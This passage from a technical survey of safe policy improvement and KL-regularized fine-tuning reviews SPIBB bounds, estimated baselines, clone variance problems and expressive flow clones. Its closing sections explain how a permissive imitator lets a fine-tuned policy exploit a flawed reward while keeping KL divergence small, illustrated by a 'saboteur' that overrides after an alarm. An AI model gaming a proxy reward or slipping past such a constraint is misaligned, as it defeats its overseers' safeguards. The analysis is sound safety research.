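Visit counts make a guarantee possible because the error in an estimated reward or transition probability shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. The new policy departs from the baseline only where that error is small, so the data give a reliable estimate of the difference in value between the two. Laroche's team prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

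ζ = (4V/(1 − γ))·√( (2/m)·log(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − (estimated improvement).

Here V is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount factor, which weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Raising m shrinks the first term but leaves fewer actions free to change.

In practice, researchers set m far below what the theorem requires. With 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95 percent confidence, a threshold of m = 7 makes the first term about 280, even though returns are at most 1. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) tested such guarantees in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* and found that they become useful only with huge amounts of data.

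Soft-SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), replaces the threshold with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s,a)·|π(a|s) − τ(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over actions and e(s,a) is an error estimate that falls as the count rises. A well-recorded action can change a lot, and a rare one only a little.

Scholl and colleagues show that the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB fails because it assumes that the expected uncertainty at the next step is at most slightly larger than the current uncertainty. In their counterexample, the only action in the starting state leads to one of n equally likely end states. Each end state receives about 1/n of the visits, so its uncertainty is about √n times that of the starting state. For any discount factor, a large enough n violates the assumption. A separate theorem in the original paper applies if the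 algorithm runs only one round of policy improvement, but the algorithm normally runs many. Scholl and colleagues built a variant that they could prove safe.

### When the baseline is itself an estimate

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both need the baseline policy's action probabilities, which developers often lack. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) instead used the action frequencies recorded in the data, and uniform random choice in states that don't appear in the data. Papers still usually assume that the baseline is known. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does too, but notes that an estimate could be used instead.

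Simão's team prove a theorem for any algorithm that, given the true baseline, is worse than it by at most ζ with probability 1 − δ. If the algorithm uses the estimate instead, its policy is worse than the true baseline by at most

ζ + (2R/(1 − γ))·√( (3·S·A + 4·log(1/δ′))/(2N) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here R is the largest one-step reward and N is the number of trajectories. The added term is of order √(SA/N).

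The proof splits the comparison in two. The original guarantee covers the gap between the new policy and the clone. The researchers apply it as if the clone had generated the data, because the data are at least as likely under the clone as under the true baseline. The added term covers the gap between the clone and the true baseline. Both of these policies visit state–action pairs at rates close to those in the data, so their rates must be close to each other. The researchers argue informally that this holds for the clone, since they fitted it to the same data and its rates should match that data better than they would match an independent sample.

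No choice of m or ε removes the added term, because these settings limit how far the new policy moves from the clone and don't bring the clone closer to the true baseline. Simão and colleagues point out that it would be absurd if they could remove it, since one could then take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had generated it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

The theorem counts trajectories instead of individual samples because the steps within a trajectory depend on one another. A million steps from three long trajectories still provide only three independent runs. For 50 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and a δ′ of 0.05, the added term is again large, at about 16 with 2,000 trajectories. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories.

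The theorem also depends on the original algorithm's guarantee. SPIBB has one, but Soft-SPIBB's proof was faulty, so only experiments support using Soft-SPIBB with an estimated baseline.

Zang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Prior Representation Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used cloning to learn a compact description of each state and found a similar additive error term. Their guarantees are weaker than those of the underlying algorithms by the clone's shortfall in return. They bound this shortfall by the clone's average error on recorded states, plus terms that depend on the amount of data and the complexity of the model class.

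### Experiments with an estimated baseline

Simão's team first tested the method on random problems with 50 states and 4 actions, where the only reward was for reaching a goal. The baseline was already close to optimal. They varied the dataset size from 10 to 2,000 trajectories and repeated each setting 250,000 times. The clone performed slightly worse than the true baseline on small datasets but soon caught up as the datasets grew. Surprisingly, both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB earned slightly more on average with the clone than with the true baseline.

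The researchers attribute this to the clone's random errors. In some states, the clone happens to take the best action more often than the true baseline does, and the new policy benefits. In others, it takes a bad action more often, but the algorithm can often avoid those states, so the errors help on balance. The same process spread the exploit in the three-action example, but it helped here because the reward was correct.

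The average doesn't show some of the risk. With very few trajectories, the worst 1 percent of SPIBB policies performed about as badly as the worst 1 percent of clones. By around 100 trajectories, their performance was close to that of the worst policies trained with the true baseline.

The second test was a simulated helicopter with continuous position and velocity and nine possible thrust actions. An episode ended with a reward of −1 if the helicopter flew too fast. If it left the valid region, it earned between −1 and 10, depending on how close it was to the top-right corner. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets for each algorithm and dataset size, and tried two kinds of clone. One was a neural network trained with log loss, and they kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. The other estimated how often each action was taken in nearby recorded states, weighting closer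 states more heavily.

| Transitions | Baseline used | Its own score | SPIBB score | Soft-SPIBB score | Chance that Soft-SPIBB improves | Soft-SPIBB, 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | True policy | 2.27 | 3.34 | 3.54 | 1.000 | 2.82 |
| 10,000 | Neural clone | 1.88 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 0.996 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | Count-based clone | 1.26 | 2.75 | 3.45 | 0.980 | 2.09 |
| 3,000 | True policy | 2.27 | 2.85 | 2.99 | 0.990 | 2.31 |
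| 3,000 | Neural clone | 1.47 | 2.29 | 2.48 | 0.760 | 1.71 |
| 3,000 | Count-based clone | 1.22 | 2.23 | 2.66 | 0.785 | 1.51 |

Scores are averages over datasets, and improvement means scoring above 2.27, the average of the true policy that supplied the data. With 10,000 transitions, using the neural clone instead of the true probabilities reduces Soft-SPIBB's gain over the true policy only a little, from 1.27 points to 1.03. With 3,000 transitions, it reduces the gain from 0.72 to 0.21 and the chance of improvement from 0.990 to 0.760.

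Using an imperfect reference still worked much better than using none. Double-DQN, a standard algorithm that uses no baseline, averaged 0.25 with 10,000 transitions and −0.77 with 3,000. RaMDP, which instead reduces the reward for rarely recorded actions, averaged 3.16 with 10,000 transitions but only 0.37 with 3,000.

### Why counts help less in new situations

In a finite problem, a developer can list every state–action pair and knows how much evidence there is about each, so the error estimate doesn't assume that one state resembles another. The clone may be wrong in any one state missing from the data. But if the data contain many trajectories, the trusted policy seldom visits the missing states, so they can't add much to the clone's average error.

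A helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same position and velocity, and a language model rarely sees the same long prompt twice. Nearly every count of exact matches is therefore zero, so the developer has to decide which recorded situations are similar enough to be informative. For the helicopter, Simão's team let each recorded transition add between 0 and 1 to an action's count, depending on its distance from the current state. Transitions beyond a chosen cutoff added nothing. The cutoff is an assumption about how quickly the right behavior changes with distance from a state. If it is wrong, the count can be high where the clone is unreliable.

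SPIBB's fallback is also weaker in a new situation when a clone replaces the true baseline. The algorithm then falls back on the clone's prediction of what the trusted policy would do, and the clone has no data for that situation either.

Simão and colleagues consider the lack of good uncertainty estimates the main limitation of SPIBB methods. Researchers had developed the existing estimates to encourage exploration, where missing an uncertain action does little harm, whereas a safety method has to identify every uncertain action.

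### Recent theory on fine-tuning clones

Two papers from 2025 study fine-tuning a cloned policy with feedback from new trials. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues ask whether the clone will ever try the actions the demonstrator takes. They require π̂(a|s) ≥ c·τ(a|s) for every state s and action a, where π̂ is the clone, τ is the demonstrator, and c is as large as possible. If c is 0.01, the clone may need 100 times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action.

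Plain cloning can fail this requirement completely, because it gives zero probability to actions missing from the data. Wagenmaker's team construct problems where, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, the clone misses an action at least half the time, and every policy limited to the clone's actions then earns at least ε less than the demonstrator. Running the clone for longer never reveals the missing action.

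Adding uniform noise makes every action possible, but it also adds mistakes in states where the clone was already right. Keeping the clone's original performance guarantee requires noise so weak that c shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. An alternative is to average over all the policies that could have produced the data, weighted by how probable each is given the data. In a finite problem with a uniform prior, this average is the same add-one estimate that *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses. It adds more randomness where data are sparser. Mixing a small share of this average into the plain clone keeps the performance guarantee and raises c to about 1/(A + H), close to the best possible value of about 1/A.

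A version of the method for continuous actions was tested on robots. On a simulated lifting task, fine-tuning involved sampling several actions and choosing the one with the highest estimated value. Starting from the new kind of clone raised the success rate from 59 to 74 percent after 1,000 trial runs. On a can-moving task, it reached 75 percent, compared with 70 for plain cloning and 78 for cloning with uniform noise. The reward in these experiments was success at the task, so they don't test whether the extra randomness makes an exploit easier to find.

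Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a hard limit in place of a penalty. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, fits a clone and calculates a Hellinger distance from it within which the expert should lie with high probability. It then learns from human preferences, considering only policies within that distance. The limit shrinks as 1/√N and is larger if the expert visits some states very rarely.

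Unlike KL divergence, the Hellinger distance (the square root of H²) obeys the triangle inequality. So if the expert is within a distance ρ of the clone, every policy the algorithm considers is within 2ρ of the expert. With ρ = 0.1, such a policy could give at most 4 percent probability to behavior the expert never shows.

Getting ρ that small is difficult. In a problem with 50 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the paper's formula gives a distance of about 5 or more after a million demonstrations. No two policies are more than √2 apart, so a limit that large excludes nothing. The paper also proves that the total shortfall during preference learning goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but the proof assumes that the expert is already optimal, so developers who fine-tune to surpass their demonstrators can't rely on it.

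### Testing the copy before fine-tuning

Since the theoretical bounds are so loose, developers have to test the particular copy they have. The most common test is held-out likelihood, the average log loss on demonstrations kept out of training. This loss exceeds KL(τ||π̂) by the entropy of the trusted policy, which measures how unpredictable its behavior is. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this entropy is generally unknown, so developers can't work out the divergence from the loss. In the three-action example, the copy's held-out loss would be 0.62 nats and a perfect copy's would be 0.61, but a developer who knew only the copy's loss would have no reason to suspect an error.

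Held-out loss can still rank two copies, because subtracting their losses cancels the entropy. But the copy with the lower loss isn't always the better starting point for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and measured how often the data source gave a response that was at least k times less likely under the model than under the source. This measure sometimes got worse during training even as the KL divergence kept falling. For large k, it also predicted better than the KL divergence whether the model would find a correct answer in many attempts.

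Calibration is a related test. If the copy gives an action a probability of 30 percent in many different states, the trusted policy should take it in about 30 percent of them. Held-out demonstrations can confirm this only for states that the trusted policy visits. The fine-tuned policy may reach other states, where the copy can be far too overconfident, with much less variety in its actions than the data justify. To check those states, developers need to run a partly fine-tuned policy and ask the demonstrators what they would do in the states it reaches. The answers go out of date as training leads the policy to new states.

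If the clone is safe to run, measuring its return tests its behavior as a whole. But the return is a poor guide to how well the clone will serve as a reference. In the helicopter experiment with 10,000 transitions, the count-based clone scored 1.26 and the neural clone 1.88, yet Soft-SPIBB averaged 3.45 with the count-based clone and 3.30 with the neural one. SPIBB did better with the neural clone. A possible reason is that Soft-SPIBB's error estimates used the same counts as the count-based clone, so both were cautious in the same places. A dangerous error can also leave the return unchanged. In the three-action example, the copy and the trusted policy both earn a true reward of 0.30, and the harm appears only after fine-tuning.

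Developers can also fit the clone several times and see where the versions disagree. Wagenmaker and colleagues draw new datasets from the original with replacement, fit a predictor to each, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. For a simple Gaussian policy, they prove that a similar procedure, which adds random noise to the data, samples exactly from the range of policies that the data leave plausible. In practice, resampling usually worked better than adding noise.

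Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the versions can share a mistake. If an action is missing from the original data, it is also missing from every resampled dataset, so every count-based clone will give it zero probability. A model class that can't represent the trusted policy will also produce similar errors each time.

The remaining test is to measure how much probability the copy gives to behavior the demonstrators never showed. Developers can compute the copy's probability for specific bad responses they already have in mind, or sample from the copy and look for others. Sampling finds common problems but can miss rare ones that fine-tuning would amplify. If the copy uses the exploit once in 10,000 responses, a check of 300 samples would miss it 97 percent of the time. Fine-tuning with a β of 0.5 and a reward of 5 for the exploit would still raise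 it to about 43 percent of responses.

When the copy shows such behavior, the demonstrations give only a lower bound on the error. If a behavior never occurs in 10,000 independent demonstrations, the trusted policy could still do it up to about 3 times in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. If the copy does it 1 percent of the time, the reference error log(π̂/τ) is at least about 3.5 nats at that confidence level, and it is infinite if the trusted policy never does it.

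## Reference policies that are too narrow

A copy can also give too little probability to an action worth taking. Suppose that in some state the trusted policy takes a good action 10 percent of the time, and this action earns 3β more reward than the alternatives. If the trusted policy is the reference, the optimal policy under the penalty takes the action 69 percent of the time. If the reference is instead a copy that gives the action a probability of 0.1 percent, the optimal policy takes it 2 percent of the time.

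The cloning bound is of limited use here because it guarantees roughly the trusted policy's reward but no improvement on it. It also applies to the optimal policy, which training may never reach when the reference is very narrow.

### How a narrow Gaussian holds the policy in place

In a Gaussian policy for a robot, a neural network usually computes the mean and variance of each action from the state. For a single action dimension, let the reference have mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the fine-tuned policy mean μ and variance σ². Then

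KL(π||π̂) = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

The squared distance between the means is divided by the reference's variance, so a confident reference makes even a small departure expensive. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, show what this does to training. The gradient that updates the policy contains the slope of the reference's log probability at the chosen action a, which is

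−(a − μ₀)/σ₀².

At a fixed distance from the reference's mean, this slope grows as 1/σ₀², and it has no upper limit as the variance approaches zero.

A narrow reference also moves the optimum itself. If the reward falls off quadratically around a best action a*, so that r(a) = −k(a − a*)²/2, the mean of the penalized optimum is a weighted average of the two preferences:

(μ₀/σ₀² + a*·k/β) / (1/σ₀² + k/β).

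The table shows all three effects for a fine-tuned policy with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.2 away from the reference's. The last column assumes that k/β is 100.

| Reference variance σ₀² | KL divergence (nats) | Size of the slope at a distance of 0.2 | How far the optimum moves toward the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 4.15 | 40 | 33% |
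| 0.001 | 23.3 | 200 | 9% |

In the top row, almost all of the divergence comes from the policy being narrower than the reference, and this part of the divergence doesn't pull the policy's mean in any direction. In the bottom row, nearly all of it comes from the distance between the means.

Dividing the reference's variance by ten has the same effect on the optimal mean as multiplying β by ten. A developer could compensate with a smaller β if the clone were equally overconfident in every state. But a clone's variance changes from state to state, and a β that suits the states where the clone is badly overconfident will be too small for the others.

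When this problem occurs in a training run, the KL penalty jumps as the policy reaches unfamiliar states, and gradients become very large. Returns become unstable or level off near those of the clone.

### Why clones are overconfident away from the data

Maximum likelihood favors a small variance wherever the demonstrator acts consistently. The cloning loss doesn't constrain the variance in states outside the demonstrations, so there it depends on how the network extrapolates.

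Rudner's team examined this on a simulated robot hand that opens a door, a task with a 39-dimensional state. They trained a standard neural network policy to imitate demonstrations and mapped its variance across states. The variance was small on the demonstrated states and fell to nearly zero away from them, where it should have been largest. It kept falling in those regions as training continued.

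The clone's mean action is also least reliable in unfamiliar states. The penalty therefore pulls hardest toward the clone's worst guesses.

### Separating the variance from the mean

Fine-tuning against a cloned reference policy could go poorly because of the policy's variance or because of its mean actions. To separate the two causes, Rudner's team tested references with the same mean actions but different constant variances of 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. The mean actions reached 60 percent of optimal performance on simulated locomotion tasks. With smaller variances, the KL penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and returns rose more slowly or collapsed. The team also tried variances below 0.001, but the gradients became too large for the computer's arithmetic.

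A constant variance is narrow everywhere, whereas a real clone's variance depends on the state. A second experiment, on the door task, came closer to the practical problem by taking the variances from different kinds of model. Every reference again had the same mean, which on its own opened the door in about 80 percent of attempts. With variances from neural networks, the fine-tuned policies succeeded at most 20 percent of the time and eventually got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, their success rate reached nearly 100 percent.

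The reference is a candidate policy and has no penalty, so the penalized optimum must earn at least as much reward as the reference. If the narrow reference had only shifted the optimum, success should have stayed near 80 percent. Instead it fell below 20 percent, so fine-tuning failed to find the optimum, as one would expect with exploding gradients.

### Remedies that did not cure it

Setting a minimum variance is the simplest fix, but it was not enough in these experiments, where the neural references failed despite a minimum of about 0.01. A minimum prevents numerical overflow, but it allows the same small variance in states that the clone's training data covers well and in states absent from that data. In the unfamiliar states, the policy needs a much wider reference to move away from a bad mean.

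Earlier researchers had added an entropy bonus to the cloning loss to reward the clone for spreading out its actions. This raised the variance mostly near the demonstrations, because training computes the bonus only on the demonstrated states. Elsewhere the variance stayed low, except in scattered regions where it was high for no evident reason. Penalizing large network weights didn't fix this either.

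An ensemble of separately trained networks seems better suited to the problem, but in the door task even ten networks gave almost no variance in some regions without data. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the spread of their means, and that spread is large only where the networks disagree. Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to produce varied predictions, was also inadequate.

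References based on ensembles or dropout did better on an easier task, controlling a simulated running robot. With 15 demonstrations, they were competitive with the Gaussian process and beat earlier methods. The Gaussian process did just as well with one demonstration as with 15, and its advantage over the networks was larger when demonstrations were scarce.

Rudner's team also tried a Laplace distribution, whose probability falls off more slowly than a Gaussian's. Its slope grows as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀², so the gradients explode less severely. But the fitted width still shrank in regions away from the data, and policies trained with this reference learned nothing useful on the hand tasks.

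### A Gaussian process as the reference

A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how similar the actions in two states should be, expressed as a function k(s, s′) called the kernel. The kernel's value is high for nearby states and falls toward zero with distance. If S is the set of recorded states, the variance of the predicted action in a new state s is

k(s,s) − k(s,S)·k(S,S)⁻¹·k(S,s).

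The subtracted term measures how much the demonstrations reduce the uncertainty at s. When s is far from every recorded state, k(s,S) is close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted and the variance returns to its starting value k(s,s). The reference policy is therefore narrow near the demonstrations and wide elsewhere, without any extra term in the loss.

With 25 door demonstrations of 200 steps each, fine-tuning against this reference reached a stable 90 percent success rate within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the method of Nair and colleagues, needed four times as many interactions and was much less stable. On locomotion tasks, BRAC, which used the same learning algorithm but with a neural clone as its reference, learned more slowly and ended with lower performance.

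A Gaussian process reference takes more computation than a neural one. Fitting the process exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of recorded steps, and each evaluation of its log probability takes time proportional to the square. On the running task, a round of training took about 12 seconds with a neural reference, whatever the size of the dataset. With the Gaussian process it took 16 seconds for 1,000 recorded steps, 18 for 5,000 and 47 for 15,000. Rudner and colleagues consider this a modest increase, which it is for small sets of demonstrations. If the extra time kept growing with the square of the number of steps, a million steps would add more than a day to every round.

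Another limit is that a kernel needs a meaningful distance between states, which is easier to define for joint angles than for camera images. The process also predicts one Gaussian per state, so it can't represent several distinct ways of doing a task. Finally, the robot in these experiments could try unfamiliar actions and learn from the results. In offline reinforcement learning it can't, so a wide reference in states without data would allow the policy to follow errors in the value function.

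### When the behavior model falls behind

The Gaussian process stayed fixed during fine-tuning. Some algorithms instead refit the reference as new data arrive, to keep the policy close to all the data recorded so far. The reference then becomes a mixture of the original demonstrators and every policy the robot has tried since.

Nair and colleagues studied this with BEAR, an offline algorithm that keeps the policy close to a fitted behavior model. They used the same running robot, with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker trajectories from a clone of the expert. Offline training worked much better with BEAR than with standard algorithms, but the policy then improved very slowly with practice. During this practice, the behavior model's log likelihood on the data fell.

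They concluded that the model could not keep up with the changing mixture and that the constraint had become too conservative. This is plausible because, if the model gives too little probability to actions the robot has recently tried, the constraint discourages those actions even though the data now include them.

The experiment doesn't prove that the poor fit caused the slow progress, because the researchers didn't test whether BEAR learned faster with an accurate model. BEAR also measures distance with a quantity other than KL divergence, so the 1/σ₀² calculation doesn't apply directly. Loosening the constraint didn't solve the problem, because performance then dropped at the start of practice, much as it did for an algorithm with no constraint.

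Nair's team responded by dropping the behavior model and weighting recorded actions by their estimated advantage. The door results suggest that an explicit reference can still work if its variance is right, although the Gaussian process never had to track new data. *Value Flows* (2025) also keeps its clone fixed during practice and adjusts the strength of the penalty to avoid excessive caution.

### A good copy of a mediocre policy

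Suppose again that one action earns 3β more than the alternatives, but that the trusted policy itself takes it only once in a thousand visits. A perfect copy will do the same, and the penalized optimum will still take the action just 2 percent of the time. The penalty has the same effect whether cloning lost the action or the trusted policy rarely took it, but better cloning helps only in the first case.

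*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this ceiling for a policy that maximizes estimated value minus the squared distance to the recorded action. At the best action the value function is flat, but the penalty still slopes toward the recorded action unless the two actions coincide. The policy can therefore improve its penalized score by moving slightly from the best action toward the recorded one, however weak the penalty. The paper extends the result to KL and likelihood penalties. The theorem doesn't quantify the lost reward, which depends on the strength of the penalty and on how poor the recorded actions are.

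A small test in the same paper uses the true value function, −‖a‖², so errors in estimating value cannot affect the result. The best action is [0, 0], but the recorded actions cluster around [2, 2]. If value and squared distance from the recorded actions have equal weight, the optimum is [1, 1]. All three kinds of penalty produced a similar compromise, although the likelihood penalty came closer to the best action.

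The paper's remedy is to change the actions the policy imitates. From halfway through training, the algorithm compares each recorded action with one proposed by a slowly updated copy of the policy. If the proposed action lies in a direction that better matches the slope of the value function, it replaces the recorded action as the target. The researchers tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a score of 100 represents expert performance.

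The average score of TD3+BC, a simple algorithm with a squared-distance penalty, rose from 75.3 to 87.7 across nine locomotion datasets. On data saved from the training history of a hopping robot, it rose from 60.9 to 101.4. Averaged over several algorithms, the gain was 7.5 points on training histories, 6.8 on data from a mediocre policy and 4.4 on data that included expert runs. This is the pattern to expect if poor recorded actions caused the ceiling.

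The mediocre actions had also protected the policy, so the full method gives a replacement less weight when its estimated value is far from what is typical for the state. Without this weighting, the average score fell to 74.3, below that of the unmodified algorithm, and the drop was largest on data with expert runs. Simply discarding recorded actions that pointed in the wrong direction gave an average of 78.7.

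Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that weakening the penalty improved scores on mediocre data and on training histories but lowered them on data with expert runs.

### What more expressive clones can fix

Some clones are too narrow because of their model class. One example is a single Gaussian fitted to the steering of drivers who pass an obstacle on either side. Suppose the drivers steer near −1 and +1 equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The best-fitting Gaussian is centered at 0 with a variance of 1.01, and its density at −1 and +1 is about an eighth of the true density. If a developer fixes the variance at 0.01 instead, the log density at −1 and +1 is 50 nats lower than at 0, and the penalty nearly rules those choices out. Dong and colleagues point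 out that an algorithm can then treat feasible actions as unsupported by the data.

Diffusion models avoid this by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps until an action remains. Flow models move a random starting point toward an action along a learned velocity field. Both can represent several separate groups of actions.

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared cloned policies on a two-dimensional target with four clusters. The Gaussian put its peak in the nearly empty center. A variational autoencoder found the clusters but also produced many points outside them. A diffusion model with 50 steps produced good samples, but the usual estimate of its density barely separated the clusters. With 10 steps, a flow model produced both good samples and the accurate density that a KL penalty needs.

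Results on full tasks are less clear-cut. The table gives average scores Chae's team report on D4RL locomotion and on OGBench, a newer and generally harder set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks.

| Method | Model of the recorded actions | OGBench | D4RL locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Gaussian class | not reported | 75.3 |
| ReBRAC | Gaussian class | 31.0 | 88.5 |
| IDQL | Diffusion | 22.9 | 82.1 |
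| CAC | Diffusion class | 25.3 | 85.1 |
| FQL | Flow | 43.6 | 71.8 |
| Flow Actor-Critic | Flow | 60.3 | 88.2 |

On OGBench, the two best methods use flows, but the diffusion methods trail ReBRAC, a carefully tuned successor to TD3+BC. Another flow method, FAWAC, averages only 16.1. Chae's team attribute much of this to how hard it is to improve a policy that generates each action in many steps. FQL avoids this problem by training a separate one-step policy and penalizing the squared distance between its actions and those of the flow clone. However, FQL scores below even TD3+BC on D4RL locomotion.

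Flow Actor-Critic uses the same kind of clone and the same one-step policy as FQL. Its main addition is to lower the estimated value of actions that the clone gives unusually low density. This raises the average score by about 17 points on OGBench and 16 on D4RL locomotion, which suggests that much of FQL's remaining weakness came from overrated actions rather than a poor clone. In another test, the researchers sampled up to 50 actions at each step and executed the one with the highest estimated value. FQL got worse as the number of samples grew, while Flow Actor-Critic held steady.

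Lowering values like this gives a narrow clone a second way to block a good action. Flow Actor-Critic gained little from online practice on simulated hand tasks with very sparse data, and Chae and colleagues suggest that the lowered values may have discouraged useful exploration.

Shortcut models learn to take both large and small steps, so a single network can generate an action quickly in a few steps or more precisely in many. In *Scaling Offline RL via Efficient and Expressive Shortcut Models*, Espinosa-Dice, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train one on the recorded actions and the value function together, with no separate clone. They argue that when the form of the behavior policy is unknown, it is better to penalize distance from the data directly. Their method averages about 52 over 40 OGBench tasks, compared with 49 for FQL and 34 for ReBRAC. On the largest ant maze, however, ReBRAC scores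 26 and their method scores 9.

They also prove that if the model fits the data well, its actions are close to the recorded distribution in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. This is reassuring about typical behavior, but the model could still give a rare action no probability at all, because moving all of that action's probability a short distance adds very little to the Wasserstein distance.

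*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) also has no separate clone, and uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network with an exactly computable likelihood, as the policy itself. It has the highest OGBench average among these methods, scoring 74.8 across ten categories of tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. In the same paper's rerun, Flow Actor-Critic scored 50.2 instead of the 60.3 its developers reported, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between papers.

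Tarasov and Katzschmann's ablations, on six of the tasks, show that the flow needs enough capacity, but that much of the result comes from parts of the system unrelated to how faithfully it models behavior. The full system scored 63.7. Cutting the flow from 14 layers to two halved the score, while flows with eight or more layers performed about as well as the 14-layer version. Training the policy to imitate by likelihood alone gave only 18.7, even after the researchers retuned the strength of imitation. Dropping the likelihood and keeping only the squared and absolute distances from recorded actions gave 57.7. Replacing the optimizer, with everything else fixed, reduced the score by 65 percent. On a task with two cubes, the system scored 8.3, below the original ReBRAC's 12.2.

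A faithful clone still reproduces the demonstrator's poor choices. *Proximal Action Replacement* raises the average D4RL locomotion score of EDP, which already uses a diffusion policy, from 82.4 to 88.0. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) instead fits the clone preferentially to recorded actions with high estimated value. It averages 52.1 on the ten OGBench categories, compared with 43.6 for FQL, whose clone imitates good and bad actions alike.

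## Reference policies that are too permissive

The Gaussian process reference in the door experiment stayed wide wherever it had no data. This helped because the experiment rewarded success at the task. The same width is risky when the reward is flawed.

Cohen and colleagues argue that very careful imitation leads to this problem. An imitator with no data on a situation can't rule much out, so it has to leave some probability on actions the demonstrator would never take. An optimizer can find those actions and build a policy on them. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, because "do whatever scores highest" is a short instruction. An imitator that favors simple explanations is especially slow to rule out such policies. If this is right, a policy can earn close to the maximum proxy reward while its KL divergence from the copy stays small.

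The designers need to trust the demonstrators only to avoid certain bad outcomes. The argument also assumes that a policy with nearly maximal proxy reward is dangerous, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

### Mixtures of models and description length

A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging over many models of the demonstrator. If h is the history so far, the probability of the next action a is

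π̂(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h)·ν(a|h),

where the sum runs over the models ν. The weight w(ν|h) is the model's prior weight times the probability that it gave to the demonstrator's past actions, rescaled so that the weights sum to one.

Suppose an imitator watches a machine operator who presses "continue" every hour and has never heard the alarm. The imitator has three models of the operator. The first always presses "continue" and has a prior weight of 0.5. The second presses "continue" or "override" with equal probability and has a weight of 0.499. The third presses "continue" until the alarm first sounds and "override" from then on, and has a weight of 0.001. After 20 quiet hours, the second model has almost no weight left, because it assigned a probability of about one in a million to the operator pressing "continue" 20 times in a row. The third model has a weight of about 0.002. It will keep that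 weight however many more quiet hours pass, because it makes the same predictions as the first model until the alarm sounds.

When the alarm does sound, the imitator gives "override" a probability of 0.2 percent, even if the real operator would never press it. If a fine-tuned policy presses "override" from then on, the first press incurs a penalty of log 501, or 6.2 nats. That press nearly rules out the model that always continues, so the imitator then gives "override" a probability close to 1 every time, and further presses add almost no penalty.

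The same arithmetic applies to every model in a mixture. The mixture gives any sequence of future actions at least w(ν|h) times the probability that ν gives it, so

KL(ν||π̂) ≤ −log w(ν|h)

over the whole future. If ν is the trusted policy, this is the reason Bayesian imitation works, since it limits the copy's total error. But the inequality holds just as well if ν is a saboteur who behaves normally until the first alarm.

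The theorem uses Solomonoff induction, the most inclusive mixture available, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its models are, roughly, all the predictors a computer program can express, and a predictor whose program is ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). No computer can calculate the mixture's predictions exactly, though *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate the prior increasingly well. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. For an event, K is the length of the shortest program that checks whether a history belongs to the event. Each extra bit in a predictor's program halves its prior weight, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the penalty for following that predictor.

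### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an event E happens for the first time at some moment, after a history h. Let U be the proxy objective, scored from 0 to 1, and let V* be the highest expected score that any policy could reach from there. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every v below V*, there is a policy π with an expected score above v and

KL(π||π̂) < ( K(U) + K(E) + K(v·P(h)) + d )·log 2.

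P(h) is the probability the mixture gave to the history, and d is a constant. The divergence is measured over all of the agent's remaining actions, for the observations that make it largest. The expected scores come from the mixture's predictions of how the world will respond, so π is nearly optimal according to the agent's beliefs but not necessarily in fact. The paper's statement of the bound divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it about twice as loose in nats, but the proof supports the tighter version.

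The proof builds the policy π as a program that searches through policies until it finds one whose expected score is above v. The program needs a description of U and a stopping threshold. It can't compute expected scores exactly, but it can compute increasingly accurate lower estimates of the expected score multiplied by P(h). The threshold is therefore v·P(h), which is why that term appears in the bound.

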